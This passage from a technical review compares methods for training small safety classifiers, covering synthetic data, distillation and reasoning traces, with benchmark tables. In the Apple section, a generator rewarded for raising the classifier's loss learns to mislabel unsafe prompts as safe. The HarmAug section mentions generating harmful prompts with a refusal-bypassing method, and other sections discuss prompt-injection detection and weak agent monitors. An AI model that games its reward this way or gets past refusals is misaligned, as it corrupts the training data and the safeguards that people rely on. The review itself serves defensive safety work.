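Quality gates then remove or rewrite bad records:

- labels that contradict the text
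- harmless prompts that have drifted into usable instructions for harm
- empty, garbled or repetitive text
- refusals by the generator that the pipeline has stored as user prompts

A refusal in Swahili once passed an English keyword filter and entered the data as a harmless prompt, so Astroware now compares the meaning of each translation with a bank of 16 typical refusals. In an Amharic trial, however, an automatic checker rejected 29 of 30 translations that manual review found accurate. Astroware switched that checker off for several African languages.

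The finished dataset has 1,259,451 records, of which 1,227,290 are for training.

### HaloGuard's scores and the missing ablation

| | HaloGuard 0.8B | HaloGuard 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Average F1, seven benchmarks | 90.9% | 92.1% |
| False-positive rate | 4.3% | 4.7% or 3.5% |
| Harmful prompts missed | 9.5% | 7.7% or 9.6% |

*HaloGuard 1.0* gives two conflicting sets of error rates for the 4B model. In one set, the larger model mainly catches more harmful prompts, while in the other it mainly raises fewer false flags. A team that wants the larger model for either reason should measure both error rates itself.

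Both models trained on the same records, so comparing them isolates the effect of size fairly well. The larger model gains 1.9 points of F1 on the multilingual PolyGuardPrompts benchmark, in addition to the 1.2 points shown in the table.

The effect of the data is much harder to measure, because Astroware didn't train the same base model on ordinary public data, or on its own data without the twins. The closest comparison is with the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, which averages 84.7% on the same seven benchmarks, 6.2 points below the small HaloGuard. Increasing Qwen3Guard from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters adds only 1.5 points.

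Nearly all of the 6.2-point lead comes from three benchmarks. HaloGuard leads by 18.4 points on ToxicChat, 17.2 on OpenAI's moderation set and 8.2 on WildGuardTest. Astroware used the training portions of ToxicChat and WildGuard as examples of style, so some of the lead on those two benchmarks may come from familiarity. OpenAI's set isn't among its listed sources, so the lead there is the best sign that the data helps on unfamiliar text. The base models also come from different generations, Qwen3.5 and Qwen3, which could explain part of any of these gaps.

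The missing ablation would take little compute. A team could replace every twin with an unrelated safe prompt, keep the number of examples the same, and train both model sizes on each version of the data. Comparing false-positive rates on hard negatives at equal recall would show what the pairs contribute and whether a larger model needs them less.

### Shieldstral's yes-or-no questions

The examples in each HaloGuard pair share vocabulary but differ in intent. *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) instead pairs the same text with different questions. Mistral's 3-billion-parameter classifier takes an instruction, a yes-or-no question such as "Does this content promote violence?" and the text to judge.

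The training set has 54.1 million examples: 45.2 million from public text datasets, 4.4 million generated ones and 4.5 million with images. Because every example is recast as a question, one model can train on datasets with different categories. For example, a violent message gets the answer "yes" to a question about violence and "no" to one about fraud. The instruction also states how strict to be, depending on which dataset the example came from. Two datasets that disagree about borderline content can therefore both be right under their own instructions, so they don't need the relabelling that Mo and colleagues did for GuardZoo.

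The generated examples start from safe texts. For each text, a language model receives a target category and a closely related one, such as physical violence and kidnapping. It rewrites the text to fit the target category but not the related one, and writes a question about each category. The new text then appears twice in the training set, with the answer "yes" to the first question and "no" to the second. Because the text is the same in both examples, the classifier has to compare it with the question to get both answers right.

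Shieldstral averages an F1 of 84.9% on text benchmarks, level with GPT-OSS-Safeguard, a 20-billion-parameter model that reasons in writing before it answers, but the two models' scores differ widely on some benchmarks. *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, Mistral's documentation page for the model, reports that Shieldstral is 12 points ahead on responses from Aegis 2.0 and almost 14 behind on prompts from RTP-LX, a multilingual toxicity test. GPT-OSS-Safeguard also leads by 94.1% to 91.3% on a test of policies that neither model trained on.

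An ablation shows what the generated examples added. The wrong-"yes" rates below follow from the published accuracy, precision and recall:

| Training data | F1, new policies | Recall | Wrong "yes" rate | F1, Aegis 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 61.1% | 46.0% | about 8% | 88.5% |
| Public and generated | 84.4% | 95.0% | about 53% | 87.1% |
| Merged model | 88.7% | 85.7% | about 13% | 88.0% |

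The 23-point gain in the second row is less impressive than it looks. About 64% of the correct answers in this test are "yes", so a model that always outputs "yes" would score about 78%. The model trained on public data scores below that, and adding the generated examples made it output "yes" far too often.

The merged model, a weighted blend of the parameters of the first two models and a general-purpose Ministral, is more convincing. It answers correctly 86.1% of the time, compared with 62.7% for the model trained on public data alone, and recovers part of the loss on Aegis 2.0.

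### Whether Shieldstral had better data or simply more

Mistral credits the result to data quality, writing that "a small model can beat much larger ones if the data is right". The ablation gives this some support, because the kind of generated text evidently mattered more than the amount. The generated texts add only about a tenth to the public text data, yet they changed results on new policies a great deal and results on a conventional benchmark very little.

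The benefit of the other 45.2 million is unknown, because no run used fewer examples. The total also overstates the amount of distinct text in the training data, since each text can appear with several questions and the team duplicated "yes" examples with new wording to balance the answers. No one trained a larger Ministral on the same examples, so the effect of model size is also unknown.

On the five prompt benchmarks reported for both models, the 0.8B HaloGuard averages 89.9% and Shieldstral 87.8%, although HaloGuard has about a quarter of the parameters and one forty-third as many training examples. The comparison is rough and somewhat unfair to Shieldstral, which uses a threshold of 0.5 throughout and can also classify responses and images and apply new policies, while HaloGuard's thresholds are tuned for each label. Still, a team that only needs to classify prompts under a fixed policy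 probably doesn't need 54 million examples.

### Fence: the full pipeline against a single pass

A fairer test keeps the model and the number of examples fixed and changes only how the examples are written. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) ran such a test at JPMorgan Chase with the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 decoder. They built two classifiers for the bank's applications. One detects prompt injection in a search tool for financial reports, and the other off-topic questions to a customer-service chatbot.

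Their training sets contain a trap. Every safe example is a real query from the logs, and every unsafe one is generated. A model could fit the data perfectly by learning to spot machine-written text, and then miss every real attack. The pipeline tries to remove the telltale signs:

1. A generator receives real queries and a definition of what to catch, and writes unsafe queries.
2. A second model, the discriminator, sees one real and one generated query, picks the generated one and explains its choice.
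3. An optimiser uses the explanations to rewrite the generator's instructions.
4. The cycle repeats until the instructions stop improving or the process reaches a set limit.

The discriminator had the same problem. When Lakara and colleagues let its instructions evolve as well, it began detecting harmful content instead of artificial writing, because the two always coincide in this data. They kept its instructions fixed after that.

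For comparison, they generated the same number of examples in a single pass. Both test sets contain only real queries that people had labelled:

| Classifier | Macro F1, single pass | Macro F1, full pipeline | Accuracy, single pass | Accuracy, full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 0.86 | 0.92 | 92% | 95% |
| Off-topic questions | 0.45 | 0.66 | 73% | 76% |

The prompt-injection result is the stronger one, with roughly 17 fewer mistakes on 581 queries. The off-topic classifier is still weak. Its test has 154 safe queries and 46 off-topic ones, so a classifier that never flags anything would be right 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of only 0.44. Compared with that baseline, single-pass training taught the model almost nothing, but the full pipeline did help. Better data clearly improved the small model, but Lakara and colleagues report one score per version and didn't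 train a larger model on either dataset, so we don't know how the benefit compares with that of a larger model.

### MultiTaskGuard: synthetic against real examples

O'Neill, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing*, compared synthetic with real training data directly. Their TaskGuard is an encoder fine-tuned for one policy on up to 5,000 examples. MultiTaskGuard first trains on a million synthetic examples covering 251,000 policies and then on fewer than 1,000 for the task at hand. (They also merge the two into a model called UniGuard, which has nothing to do with the UniGuard that Pham and colleagues trained on five formats.)

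They tried two base encoders, RoBERTa-large and Multilingual-E5-large, both well under a billion parameters. These are the average F1 scores on the six benchmarks they used for both:

| Base encoder | Classifier | Synthetic data | Real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | TaskGuard | 57.9% | 56.5% |
| RoBERTa | MultiTaskGuard | 68.0% | 63.1% |
| Multilingual-E5 | TaskGuard | 84.0% | 83.8% |
| Multilingual-E5 | MultiTaskGuard | 91.0% | 90.8% |

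Synthetic and real fine-tuning data give almost the same results with the stronger encoder, while synthetic data is 1 to 5 points better with the weaker one. The choice of encoder makes a much larger difference, 23 to 28 points. The exception is a seventh benchmark, OpenAI's moderation set, where the E5 version of TaskGuard scores 70.2% with synthetic data and 86.7% with real data from a similar domain. The average can therefore hide poor results on a category or style that the generator missed.

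The effect of adding more examples is harder to judge. MultiTaskGuard, which trains on a million more examples than TaskGuard, averages 88.5% on four hand-labelled tests, compared with 86.2% for TaskGuard. This gain is modest, and some of it may come from the two terms that MultiTaskGuard's training adds to the loss. The benefit is clearer when a team adds a new policy. MultiTaskGuard performs almost as well before task-specific training as after it, and it needs about one pass over the new examples, compared with eight for TaskGuard.

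The training input includes a written rationale, such as a sentence explaining why the prompt is unsafe, which gives away the answer. The paper doesn't make clear whether the test inputs also had rationales. If they did, the scores would be inflated. MultiTaskGuard's 97.2% on ToxicChat looks suspiciously high compared with about 84% for HaloGuard and Shieldstral. But the RoBERTa version scores only 56.7% on the same test, which would be surprising if the test inputs gave away the answer.

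### Adversarial generation at Apple, July 2025

In *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training*, Ilin, Matevosyan and colleagues (2025) varied the amount of synthetic data for a 300-million-parameter classifier. Increasing it from 100,000 to a million examples raised F1 on WildGuard's test from 0.776 to 0.855 but lowered it on ToxicChat from 0.589 to 0.554.

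Selecting examples helped much more than adding them. Ilin and colleagues kept only the generated prompts whose embeddings (vectors that represent meaning) were close to those of real ToxicChat examples. F1 on ToxicChat rose from 0.55 to 0.77 with a smaller training set. Because the filter favors prompts that resemble the test data, the gain may not carry over to other traffic, but a team can filter using samples of its own traffic instead.

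They also tried to generate harder examples. They trained a 7-billion-parameter generator on prompts the classifier found difficult, and had it write 10,000 more. In later rounds they rewarded the generator whenever its prompts gave the classifier a high loss. The ToxicChat results got worse:

| Stage | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Before generation | 0.686 | 0.737 |
| Generator trained on hard examples | 0.572 | 0.783 |
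| One round of rewards | 0.566 | 0.776 |
| Two rounds of rewards | 0.470 | 0.694 |

The first fall in F1 could be a threshold problem, because AUPRC rose at the same time and F1 improved on the other three tests. The later decline happened because the classifier trained on wrong labels. The generator had learned to write unsafe prompts when the label was "safe", since that was the easiest way to get a high loss. A team that rewards difficulty should first have a separate model or a person confirm each label, and give no reward if the label is wrong.

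### Synthetic text that doesn't resemble user traffic

The usual symptom is a high score on generated validation examples and a much lower one on real requests. A validation set from the same generator as the training data can't reveal the problem, because it has the same style. Baszta's synthetic prompts had a related weakness, since they copied the style of the benchmark later used to measure their value.

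Training a simple model to separate real safe prompts from generated safe ones can show whether the generated text has a recognisable style. If the model separates them easily, the safety classifier can use that style as a shortcut when one label has mostly real prompts and the other mostly generated ones. Mixing real and generated text under both labels removes this shortcut. Using real prompts as style examples and filtering by similarity, as Apple does, also make generated text closer to real text, but the essential safeguard is a test set made only of real, human-labelled requests, as in Fence.

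### Gaps inherited from the generator

Generated training data leaves out examples that the generating model refuses to write or can't write. Models that translated HaloGuard's harmful prompts refused 5% to 20% of them in a typical language, and more in languages with little online text. The missing examples are probably the most serious ones. Paraphrasing existing examples also doesn't add categories that they lack. The Apple classifier scored 0.632 on OpenAI's moderation set with its original data and 0.647 with a million generated examples, and Ilin and colleagues suspect that their sources lacked some of the set's categories.

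These gaps show up as errors that cluster in one category or language and persist in a larger model. HaloGuard has a severe case:

| Language group | FPR, 0.8B | FPR, 4B | Missed harm, 0.8B | Missed harm, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 17.6% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| Indic | 68.5% | 60.7% | 5.8% | 9.3% |
| Southeast Asian | 62.7% | 52.6% | 8.7% | 12.0% |

A model with five times the parameters still flags more than half of safe prompts in the two worst language groups. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes this to thin coverage and says these groups have the smallest shares of harmful examples. But its own figures show that harmful prompts make up 28.7% of the Indic data and only 25.4% of the Chinese, Japanese and Korean data, where the false-positive rate is a third as high. Too few harmful examples would also be an odd reason for a classifier to flag too many prompts.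 The training data may well be at fault, for instance because the safe prompts were poorly translated, but Astroware hasn't tested that.

To find gaps early, a team can count the examples that survive filtering in each category and language, and test the classifier on human-written prompts in each. A second generator that refuses different requests can fill some of the gaps. This may not take many examples. MiniGuard, a classifier covered in the next section, used 1,200 targeted ones.

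### Damage from fine-tuning on ordinary instructions

New examples can also erase what a classifier has already learned. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned three finished safety classifiers on 2,000 harmless examples from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions and answers. On 20 harmful prompts, the refusal rate of the 2-billion-parameter Granite Guardian fell from 85% to 0%, and WildGuard's fell from 35% to 5%. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 also degraded, though its internal signals still separated harmful from harmless prompts.

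All of Granite Guardian's outputs became ambiguous, neither refusals nor harmful answers. This is consistent with a model that has learned to chat and lost the ability to give verdicts. The failure is serious for a filter, because the product using it no longer gets a usable label.

The size of the damage is uncertain. Hossain and colleagues tested only twenty prompts and scored the outputs by looking for refusal keywords, although these classifiers normally output a label. WildGuard scored 35% before any fine-tuning, which suggests that the measure doesn't capture how well it classifies. Granite Guardian's internal separation between harmful and harmless prompts also dropped to exactly zero, which could reflect a complete collapse or a numerical error.

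Their remedy adds a penalty to the training loss. They first find the directions in the model's internal signals that best separate harmful from harmless prompts, and store them in a matrix U for each layer. During fine-tuning the model also processes a small set of safety prompts, and the penalty is

average over safety prompts of Σ ‖F ⊙ Uᵀ(h − h₀)‖²

where the sum runs over layers, h is the model's current signal, h₀ is the signal before fine-tuning, and F gives more weight to the directions that matter most. The penalty grows as the model drifts along those directions, while other changes cost nothing. With it, Granite Guardian refused 75% of the harmful prompts, or 15 of 20 compared with the original 17.

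Few teams would train a classifier on plain instructions and answers, but many will fine-tune one on their own domain. Two simpler precautions are to mix some of the original safety examples into the new training data and to blend the old and new parameters, as in Shieldstral. With either precaution, a team should rerun a fixed test after every round of fine-tuning and check the new version against the previous one on recall, false-positive rate and the share of outputs with a valid verdict.

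## Training a small classifier on a larger model's output

A larger model can label training examples as well as write them, and a small classifier can learn to reproduce those labels. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) named this method distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. The large model is called the teacher and the small one the student. They argued that training can use a huge amount of computation and doesn't have to run in real time, while a deployed model has to answer many users quickly.

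### Labels, probabilities and written reasoning

In the simplest form of distillation, the teacher labels each example and the student trains on those labels with the usual cross-entropy loss. These hard labels don't record how confident the teacher was. Suppose the teacher's raw value is 4 for an open threat and 1 for a borderline joke. The teacher's probabilities of "unsafe" are then 0.98 and 0.73, but both examples get the hard label "unsafe".

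Hinton and colleagues trained the student on the teacher's probabilities, softened with the same temperature T that calibration uses. At T = 4, the threat scores 0.73 and the joke 0.56. For one example with true label y, the loss is

L = λ × CE(y, q) + (1 − λ) × T² × CE(p_T, q_T)

where CE is cross-entropy, q is the student's ordinary probability, and p_T and q_T are the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature T. The weight λ sets how much the true label counts. Raising the temperature shrinks the gradients of the second term by a factor of about T², so the formula multiplies that term by T² to keep the balance. After training, the student runs at T = 1.

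In an early test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. The smaller network made only 74 when it also learned to match the large one's probabilities. Those probabilities show, for example, which 2s look like 3s and which look like 7s. A safe-or-unsafe verdict has only one probability, so a safety classifier probably has less to gain.

The teacher can also write out its reasoning. Hsieh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distilling Step-by-Step!*, gave the student two separate tasks, marked by a prefix on the input. With one prefix it outputs the label, and with the other it outputs the teacher's rationale:

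L = label loss + c × rationale loss

where c is a constant. In deployment the product asks only for the label, so the student never has to write the rationale.

On ANLI, a test of whether one text follows from another, rationales helped a 220-million-parameter student only when it learned to write them as a separate task from predicting the label. It scored 43.6% with ordinary fine-tuning, 49.6% with the separate rationale task, and 43.5% when it had to write the rationale and the label in a single output.

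### MiniGuard's results on a benchmark and in production

Prem's *MiniGuard-v0.1* describes a classifier that the AI company built from the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3. The model dates from November 2025, according to a hosting company's listing, Featherless' *MiniGuard v0.1* (2025). Prem added five changes one after another:

1. It fine-tuned Qwen3 on NVIDIA's Nemotron safety dataset.
2. It added a short piece of teacher reasoning to the training outputs. The deployed model leaves this out.
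3. It added about 1,200 synthetic examples aimed at mistakes seen in production, many of them built around words such as "kill", "shoot" and "hot".
4. It averaged the weights of the three best checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during a single training run.
5. It converted the model to 8-bit precision to make it cheaper to run.

The benchmark is the English test portion of the Nemotron dataset. Production scores are relative to NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter Nemotron classifier:

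| Model or added step | Macro F1, benchmark | Relative macro F1, production |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B, untrained for the task | 52.5 | not reported |
| Plain fine-tuning | 85.0 | not reported |
| Reasoning traces | 88.6 | 85.6% |
| Targeted examples | 89.3 | 87.2% |
| Weight averaging | 89.2 | 92.3% |
| 8-bit precision | 89.3 | 91.1% |
| Nemotron 8B | 89.7 | 100% |

Ordinary fine-tuning produced most of the benchmark gain. It also allows a rough comparison of model size, because the 8B model was trained on the same dataset, as NVIDIA's *llama-3_1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* confirms. With ordinary fine-tuning, the small model is 4.7 points behind the 8B model, and the reasoning traces recover 3.6 of those points. The two models also differ in base model and training recipe, so size may not account for the whole gap.

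MiniGuard's benchmark score is 99.5% of the larger 8B model's, but in production the deployed version scores about 9% lower than the 8B model. Prem gives only relative scores. For example, if the 8B model had a macro F1 of 80 in production, MiniGuard's would be about 73. The benchmark comes from the same source as the training data, so it tests both models on familiar text.

Weight averaging gave the largest production gain that Prem measured, at 5.1 points, compared with 1.6 for the targeted examples. It changes neither the training data nor the model's size, because each weight in the final model is the mean of that weight in the three checkpoints. Individual checkpoints overfit to their most recent training batches, and averaging reduces some of that overfitting. It lowered the benchmark score by 0.1, so a team that tested only on the benchmark would probably have dropped it. A larger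 classifier can use the same technique, so the gain doesn't make size less useful.

These are a vendor's results for its own product, and Prem doesn't report how many production examples it used. Prem also designed the targeted examples after studying failures on production data. If the same data was also used as the test, the 1.6-point gain is too optimistic. The effect of reasoning traces in production is unknown, because Prem gives no production score for plain fine-tuning.

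The same test suggests that size matters more on real traffic than on benchmarks. Qwen3Guard scored 72.1% with 0.6 billion parameters, 78.0% with 4 billion and 82.1% with 8 billion, a rise of 10 points. The same increase in size added only 1.5 points on HaloGuard's seven benchmarks. MiniGuard still beat all three Qwen3Guard models, although part of its lead could come from a policy closer to the one used for the production labels.

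### HarmAug, 2024

In *HarmAug*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) distilled the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 into DeBERTa, an encoder with 435 million parameters. They started from WildGuard's training set, but its harmful prompts were too similar to one another for DeBERTa to learn to recognise new ones.

A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote 100,000 more harmful prompts. Plain requests worked only about 13% of the time because the model usually refused, so the prompts were generated with a method that bypasses refusals. Other models then wrote a refusal and a harmful response to each prompt. The teacher labelled each prompt alone, with the refusal, and with the harmful response. The student trained on these examples and the original data, with equal weight on the true label and the teacher's output.

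The scores are averages over four benchmarks and three training runs:

| Model | Training data | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | As released | 70.8 | 77.2 |
| DeBERTa 435M | Original | 72.7 | 79.6 |
| DeBERTa 435M | Original and generated | 73.6 | 83.6 |
| DeBERTa 184M | Original and generated | 70.9 | 80.9 |
| DeBERTa 142M | Original and generated | 67.8 | 79.5 |
| DeBERTa 71M | Original and generated | 64.4 | 75.9 |

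On AUPRC, the 142-million-parameter student trained with the generated data matches the 435-million-parameter student trained without it, so the extra data helped about as much as tripling the model's size. The smaller student is still 5 points behind on F1, though some of that difference could come from the classification threshold.

With the same training data, increasing model size from 71 to 435 million parameters added 9 points of F1 and 8 of AUPRC. The choice of base model also matters. The 184-million-parameter DeBERTa outscored the 335-million-parameter BERT by 2.4 points of F1 after the same training.

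The student's lead over its teacher in average AUPRC comes from ToxicChat, where the student scores 75.5 and the teacher 48.2. On the other three benchmarks together, the teacher is slightly ahead, at 86.7 to 86.3.

Lee and colleagues also found that generating more prompts helped, but with diminishing returns between 20,000 and 100,000. Of the six models they tried as generators, the smallest gave the best AUPRC. Hard labels from the teacher worked better than softened probabilities at every temperature tested. This fits the idea that the probabilities behind a two-class verdict add little information to the verdict itself.

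### DT-Guard and intent labels

HarmAug's student model learns only to give a verdict. *DT-Guard* (Liu, Miao and colleagues at Ant Group, 2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 to name the user's intent and the category of harm before it gives a verdict. The intent is "normal", "risky" or "attack", where an attack uses a jailbreak or a similar trick. This should help the model distinguish between requests that share a topic but have different purposes.

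The large language model GLM-5.1 annotated 1.9 million existing examples with reasoning, intent, category and verdict. If its verdict matched the original label, the example stayed in the dataset. If not, GLM-5.1 judged the example three more times. If all three runs agreed on a new label, a human expert either confirmed it or removed the example. If the runs disagreed, the example was labeled "borderline". After further balancing, 811,897 examples remained.

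The next table shows average F1 over 10 prompt benchmarks and over 7 response benchmarks. The last column is the mean of the two averages. The deployed model does not write out its reasoning in any of these tests.

| Training | Prompts | Responses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels without intent | 85.5 | 84.7 | 85.1 |
| Intent added | 86.3 | 84.8 | 85.6 |
| Intent, reasoning on every example | 83.1 | 82.4 | 82.8 |
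| Intent, reasoning on half | 84.0 | 83.9 | 84.0 |
| Intent, reasoning on all borderline and half of the rest | 85.9 | 86.0 | 86.0 |
| Further fine-tuning on hard cases | 86.5 | 86.3 | 86.4 |
| Preference training | 88.6 | 87.0 | 87.8 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, for comparison | 85.2 | 86.3 | 85.8 |

For the last two training stages, Liu and colleagues ran the classifier three times on each training example. They skipped examples that it got right every time. Examples that it got wrong every time went into another round of fine-tuning with written reasoning. Where it was right only once or twice, they paired a correct output, y⁺, with a wrong one, y⁻, and used direct preference optimisation (DPO):

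L = −log σ( β × [ log(P(y⁺) / P₀(y⁺)) − log(P(y⁻) / P₀(y⁻)) ] )

P is the probability that the current model assigns to an output, P₀ is the probability before this stage, σ is the logistic function, and β sets the strength of the preference. The loss falls as the correct output becomes more likely relative to the wrong one.

This stage added 1.4 points, the largest gain of any single step. Intent labels added only 0.5 points, nearly all of it on prompts. The ablation has one score per version, so a 0.5-point gain could easily be due to chance.

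DT-Guard scores 2.0 points higher than the 8B Qwen3Guard, which scores 1.6 points higher than the smallest Qwen3Guard on the same benchmarks. The better training therefore raised the score more than the increase in size did, but Liu and colleagues didn't give an 8B model the same training, which might have helped it just as much.

Including reasoning in every training example lowered DT-Guard's score by 2.8 points but raised MiniGuard's by 3.6. DT-Guard's score probably fell because a model trained always to reason first has not been trained to give its verdict directly, as it must in deployment. Hsieh and colleagues avoided this problem by using separate tasks. Prem also changed the instruction when it wanted reasoning, which may have worked like Hsieh and colleagues' prefix. A team that trains on reasoning traces should include plenty of examples in the exact output format it will deploy.

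In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) instead distilled reasoning into a student's internal signals. They added 32 special tokens to the end of the input and trained the student so that its signals at those tokens resembled those the teacher produces while writing its reasoning. The student had a higher F1 than its teacher in six of nine tests, though no difference exceeded 1.5 points, and it ran 19 times faster. The student has 8 billion parameters, so it is still unclear whether a much smaller model could learn the reasoning this way.

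### The work of larger models inside the data

Larger models made much of MiniGuard's training data, even though its results appear to favour better data over a larger model. Its reasoning traces came from the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard, and its targeted examples from the 36-billion-parameter Hermes 4.3. (Prem's main text credits the traces to Nemotron 8B, but its more detailed appendix names the 120B model.) Even MiniGuard's plain fine-tuning used a dataset that NVIDIA describes as synthetically curated. NVIDIA's *nemotron content safety reasoning 4b* describes a 4-billion-parameter classifier trained on traces from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. DT-Guard relies on GLM-5.1 in the same way, and Qwen3Guard on a 235-billion-parameter labeller.

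So these results don't show that good data makes large models unnecessary. They show that a large model can do its work before deployment.

Hsieh and colleagues compared teachers of different sizes by training the same student on rationales from a 540-billion-parameter model and from a 20-billion-parameter one. On ANLI, the larger teacher raised accuracy by 6.0 points and the smaller one by 4.6. On arithmetic problems, the gains were 2.9 and 0.4 points. A smaller teacher may be good enough when it can do the task well. HarmAug's smallest generator worked best, but the 8B teacher still supplied the labels. Neither Prem nor Liu and colleagues trained the same student with a smaller teacher, so it is unclear how much of their gains depends on the teacher's size.

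For a team choosing what to deploy, the cost of running a classifier matters more than where its knowledge came from. The teacher labels the training data once, while the student runs on every request. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) used the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 to label about 97,000 prompts, which took 7.9 hours on a single graphics card with 8 GB of memory. A product with a million requests a day would have to repeat that labelling job about ten times a day if it used the teacher as its filter.

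The case for distillation also holds when the teacher is larger and costs more per example. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* distills GPT-5.4 into a classifier for AI agents on the grounds that running GPT-5.4 at every step of an agent's work would cost too much and take too long.

### Errors and policies that the student inherits

A student trained only on its teacher's labels also learns its teacher's systematic mistakes. Cruz Filho and colleagues found two such mistakes in Llama Guard 3, which often missed personal information and labelled some prompts as safe in two collections that contain only harmful prompts. They corrected the wrong labels they could identify, which was possible only because the sources showed what the labels should have been.

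Student models can even copy labeling patterns that have nothing to do with safety. Only 13 of the 25,997 unsafe labels in the main training set listed more than one category, and the 0.5-billion-parameter student never listed two categories in the test, although its output format allowed it.

On the decision to flag or let through, the students came close to the teacher:

| Model | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
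|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | 73.6% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 70.8% | 3.8% |
| DistilBERT 66M | 77.1% | 10.3% |

All the students did badly on harmful advice, with an F1 of about 20%. Cruz Filho and colleagues conclude that the definition of the category is at fault, because models of very different sizes fail in the same way. That shared failure is weak evidence for their conclusion, though the definition may well be unclear. The students learned the category from the teacher's labels, so they would probably fail on it even if a larger or better-trained model could classify it correctly.

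True labels can limit the damage. At T = 1, the distillation loss is lowest when the student's score is

q = λy + (1 − λ)p

where p is the teacher's probability. Take a group of unsafe prompts to which the teacher gives p = 0.1. With λ = 0.5 the student learns to score them 0.55 and just manages to flag them at a threshold of 0.5. With λ = 0.2 it learns 0.28 and misses them. Hinton and colleagues usually got their best results with a low weight on the true labels, but that advice is risky when the teacher is confidently wrong about a whole topic.

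Islam and colleagues therefore ignore the teacher's verdict on any example where it contradicts the true label. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) discards the teacher's whole output in such cases. *ConsisGuard* (2026) gives the teacher the written policy and the correct verdict, asks only for a rationale, and removes rationales that don't follow from the policy. All three methods need reliable labels, so distillation still requires the label checks described earlier.

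A teacher model can be accurate under its own policy and still mislabel cases that matter to the product. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 8B flagged 85% of a curated set of violations but only 54% of prompt-injection attacks on AI agents. It wrongly blocked about 10% of safe cases in both tests. An agent monitor trained on Llama Guard's labels would learn to miss many of those attacks, whatever the monitor's size.

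A general-purpose teacher can instead label examples according to the product's own policy. *MobileGrail* (2026) trains a classifier for agents that operate phone apps. The teacher, Gemini 3.8 Flash, gets detailed rules for each app and many worked examples, while the student gets a much shorter prompt and learns the rules from the teacher's outputs. The deployed student doesn't need the rules in its prompt, but if an app's rules change, the team has to label new examples with the teacher and retrain the student instead of just editing a prompt.

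## Choosing between an encoder, a decoder and written reasoning

A classifier can use more computation without having more parameters. For example, a decoder that writes out its reasoning before each verdict has to run again for every token it writes. Some teams accept the extra computation in the hope of judging difficult cases better, so written reasoning is another way to use a budget that could go to better data or a larger model. Teams that want written reasoning need a decoder, because an encoder only outputs scores.

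### What written reasoning costs

An encoder scores an input in one pass, while a decoder that generates T tokens needs about T + 1. The cost of a pass is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, N, so Na estimates

decoder cost / encoder cost ≈ (T + 1) × (N of decoder / N of encoder)

A 1.24-billion-parameter decoder is 3.14 times the size of LeanGuard, Na's encoder with 395 million parameters. If the decoder writes 100 tokens, the ratio is 101 × 3.14, or about 317. With 254 tokens, it is about 800. Na's headline figure is lower, at about 100.

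The formula overstates the amount of computation because it assumes that the model rereads the whole input for every generated token. In practice, a decoder stores its intermediate results, so each later pass processes only one new token. For an input of n tokens, the ratio is closer to (1 + T/n) × 3.14, which is about 7 with 200 input tokens and 254 generated ones. But the passes must still run one after another, and each one loads all the model's weights from memory. T + 1 is therefore a better guide to the wait for a single request on an otherwise idle machine.

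Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner*, measured the cost for Llama decoders of three sizes on one H100 graphics card:

| Model | Tokens, labels only | Tokens, with reasoning | Time, labels only | Time, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 19 | 254 | 8.4 ms | 26.6 ms |
| 3B | 20 | 258 | 10.5 ms | 30.3 ms |
| 8B | 17 | 260 | 13.9 ms | 35.8 ms |

Reasoning takes about 13 times as many tokens but only about three times as long. These times must be averages over many requests processed together, because no 1B model generates 254 tokens one by one in 27 milliseconds. Reasoning on a busy server therefore adds much less time per query than the formula would give. But the 1B model with reasoning still takes nearly twice as long per query as the 8B model without it. A team that can accept the delay of written reasoning on a small classifier can therefore usually run a larger classifier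 that only gives labels.

### LeanGuard: the same examples with and without reasoning

To find out whether reasoning is worth that cost, Na trained models on the 127,465 examples of the GuardReasoner dataset, each of which has both labels and a reasoning trace. One version of each decoder learned to write the trace and then the verdict. The other learned to output only the verdict. The data, optimiser and training schedule were the same. The scores are F1, averaged over three tasks (harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals) and three training runs:

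| Base model | With reasoning | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1.24B decoder | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base, 220M encoder-decoder | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large, 395M encoder (LeanGuard) | – | 82.90 |

The Llama row matters most because only the reasoning changes, and it shows no gain. But the runs varied by up to 0.4 points, so a gain of nearly a point is still possible. Na gives little weight to the T5 result because that model's errors may build up as it generates text.

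LeanGuard outscores both versions of the decoder and also the released 1B GuardReasoner, which reached 82.05 in Na's tests. LeanGuard's lead over the decoders is weak evidence about encoders in general, because ModernBERT has newer pretraining. Na claims only that a small encoder is enough for these benchmarks.

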